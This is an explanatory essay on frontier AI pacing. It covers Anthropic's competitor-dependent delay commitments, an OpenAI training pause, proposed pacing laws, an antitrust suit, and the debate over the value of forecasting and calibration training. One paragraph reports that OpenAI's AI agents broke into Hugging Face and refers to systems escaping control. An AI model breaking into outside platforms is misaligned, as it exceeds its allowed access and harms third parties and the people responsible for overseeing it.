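According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

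Anthropic's policy now includes commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall level of risk reduction.

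These commitments make forecasts about rivals as important as forecasts about danger. Suppose Anthropic's analysts think there is a 30% chance that a competitor will catch up within six months, when the evidence supports 10%. This error could lead the company to end a useful delay, even if its forecasts about danger were accurate. Its staff may also have a motive to overestimate the competitor, since a close rival would free them from having to wait. As in the reporting model, training would correct the honest part of the error but not the motivated part. The forecast is easy to score, though, because the competitor's releases will be public after six months.

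CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports on a July 2026 meeting of companies that have signed the EU Code. At the meeting, the EU's AI Office stressed that some clauses let companies change their safety approach because of competitors, and that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. As its own safeguard, Anthropic requires its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in addition to the two executives, to approve the Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

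OpenAI slowed its model development alone in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

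This doesn't contradict the game, because a two-week pause sets a company back much less than falling behind for good, and OpenAI bears much of the damage when its own systems escape control. But it suggests that a visible accident can prompt a company to act when estimates alone had not. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new precautions, adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

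Others have called for a slowdown that doesn't depend on one company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

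A jump in capability would trigger Amodei's proposed 90-day wait, so nobody would have to agree on the probability of disaster first. That makes the rule easier to apply when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. But officials with the power to block risky training would have to decide how much risk is too much. They would need good estimates more than the companies would, because a company that has to wait anyway gains little from a better estimate of whether it should wait.

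Antitrust law may prevent the companies from arranging a slowdown themselves. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

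If the subscribers win, companies will have to be more careful about agreements that would let both players in the game hold back. Even if they lose, the threat of a lawsuit makes cooperating riskier. A law that made every company wait would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on an agreement. Estimating risks together is also a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down, and the EU Code explicitly mentions joint estimates by companies. But if both companies then learned that the chance of disaster was 20% rather than 5%, they would still need some way to stop racing.

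### Did $100 million change any decisions?

Philanthropists have spent heavily on forecasting in the hope of improving choices like these. In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market site, argued that they should stop. The forecaster estimated that funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had spent nearly $100 million, mostly on platforms, tournaments, research and software. The forecaster could point to no important decision that a forecast had demonstrably improved, whereas other donations had freed hens from cages and saved lives with malaria nets.

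The critic also argued that funders kept paying for forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong, and because it feels productive even when nobody uses the result. If funders valued the answers, the critic said, they would spend most of the money on teams that answer important questions, not on more platforms.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars, replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need more safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. He considers think tanks a fairer comparison than malaria nets because their influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. He conceded that the impact had fallen far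 short of his hopes.

The institute's chief executive has acknowledged that he depends on this funding. The critic would gain status if people thought forecasting useful, which makes the critic's attack more credible, but a record of successful betting doesn't let anyone see how confidential decisions are made.

Outsiders can check some of the institute's claims. Major reports on AI safety cite its work, which shows that the people writing them read it. The best public example of its work affecting a decision is a grant programme. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and the results showed that progress on those tests wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's impact. According to the chief executive, people told the institute that these findings were one reason Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better tests.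 The public announcement cites the tournament. The forecast of fast progress on tests was right, though progress was even faster than the participants expected.

The claim about company policies is much harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their frameworks but state the thresholds in words, so readers can't tell whether a forecast influenced them. Even if one did, it might not have improved the policies. One participant in the dispute objected that superforecasters had given human extinction only a 1% chance, and that advice based on such figures could have weakened the policies. The institute answered that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and specialists agree more closely.

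The institute shows confidential case studies to its funders and lets them assess the value. This is better than asking funders to trust it, but people who have already paid for the work are not ideal judges of it. A neutral reviewer could read the same documents in confidence. The most useful evidence would be a dated note, written before the decision-maker sees the forecast, of what they plan to do, which could be compared with what happened afterwards. Few organizations write such notes, but a funder could require them.

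One researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies suggested estimating the hypothetical value of all the confidential projects together. She was confident that the organizations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected most to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 1% more effective, the benefit would be $10 million a year, which would repay $100 million in ten years. If the improvement were 0.1%, repayment would take a century. Nobody knows either percentage, so this calculation can't settle the dispute, but it shows that an effect small enough to easily go unnoticed could justify the cost.

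Little of the $100 million seems to have gone to teaching officials or company staff to state better probabilities. The critic's argument, if correct, is a warning about what happens to forecasts nobody has asked for, and is weaker evidence on whether training would help the people who already make estimates.

### Training for people who work on AI policy

The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organization, tried to connect forecasts with advice officials could use. In early 2026 it published forecasts on five AI scenarios, with subjects including the abilities of AI agents, effects on jobs and autonomous weapons. It then invited people to write policy advice based on the forecasts. Each entrant chose a political leader to advise, set out the options on a four-page template like those British officials use, and recommended one of the options. Judges with experience in fields such as national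 security, energy and AI policy graded the 29 entries.

The format came from the organizer, a former Treasury official, who thinks most writing on AI policy resembles a review of technical risks, which doesn't help an official who has 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He wanted entrants to skip the early stages of drawing attention to a problem and write what a leader would need to make the decision.

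The exercise tested whether people could turn a forecast into advice. It couldn't show whether the forecast improved the advice, because every writer was given one. It also couldn't show whether a minister would have followed the advice. The centre planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers. A second round could give half of the writers a 10% forecast for an event and the other half a 40% forecast for the same event. If both halves gave the same advice, either the leader's threshold for acting lay outside that range or the writers weren't using the number.

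The centre's director says that a minister's private office would probably send back a bare percentage as too technical, and that some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. An official who has learned to say 60% instead of 80% may therefore have to explain how the difference affects the minister's choice, for example by saying which option is better at 60% and how much higher the risk would have to be for another to be better.

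Some people who work on AI have had forecasting lessons. The director reports leading workshops and small projects with British government teams, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. He has also worked with leading AI companies. He gives no before-and-after scores, so his account doesn't show whether anyone became better calibrated, and it's unclear how much of this work was calibration practice. Kelly and Mandel's study of intelligence analysts is closer to the kind of test AI officials would need.

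Lack of money has also been an obstacle. A couple of years earlier, the director had interested both the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials in forecasting workshops, but he couldn't find the money to run them or to pay for the six months it would have taken to get through procurement. Giving all 50,000 officials a course as long as the one Kelly and Mandel tested would take 150,000 to 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred person-years of work. A government could start with the few dozen people whose estimates reach a minister or determine whether a model stays on the market.

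Companies could start calibration training with the people who draft and review their risk assessments. Anthropic wants the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have experience with tests for dangerous abilities, reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company, but it doesn't ask whether their past estimates were accurate. A reviewer could meet every requirement and still call a risk "unlikely" three times as often as the evidence warrants, and nobody would notice unless someone compared the reviewer's estimates with what happened.
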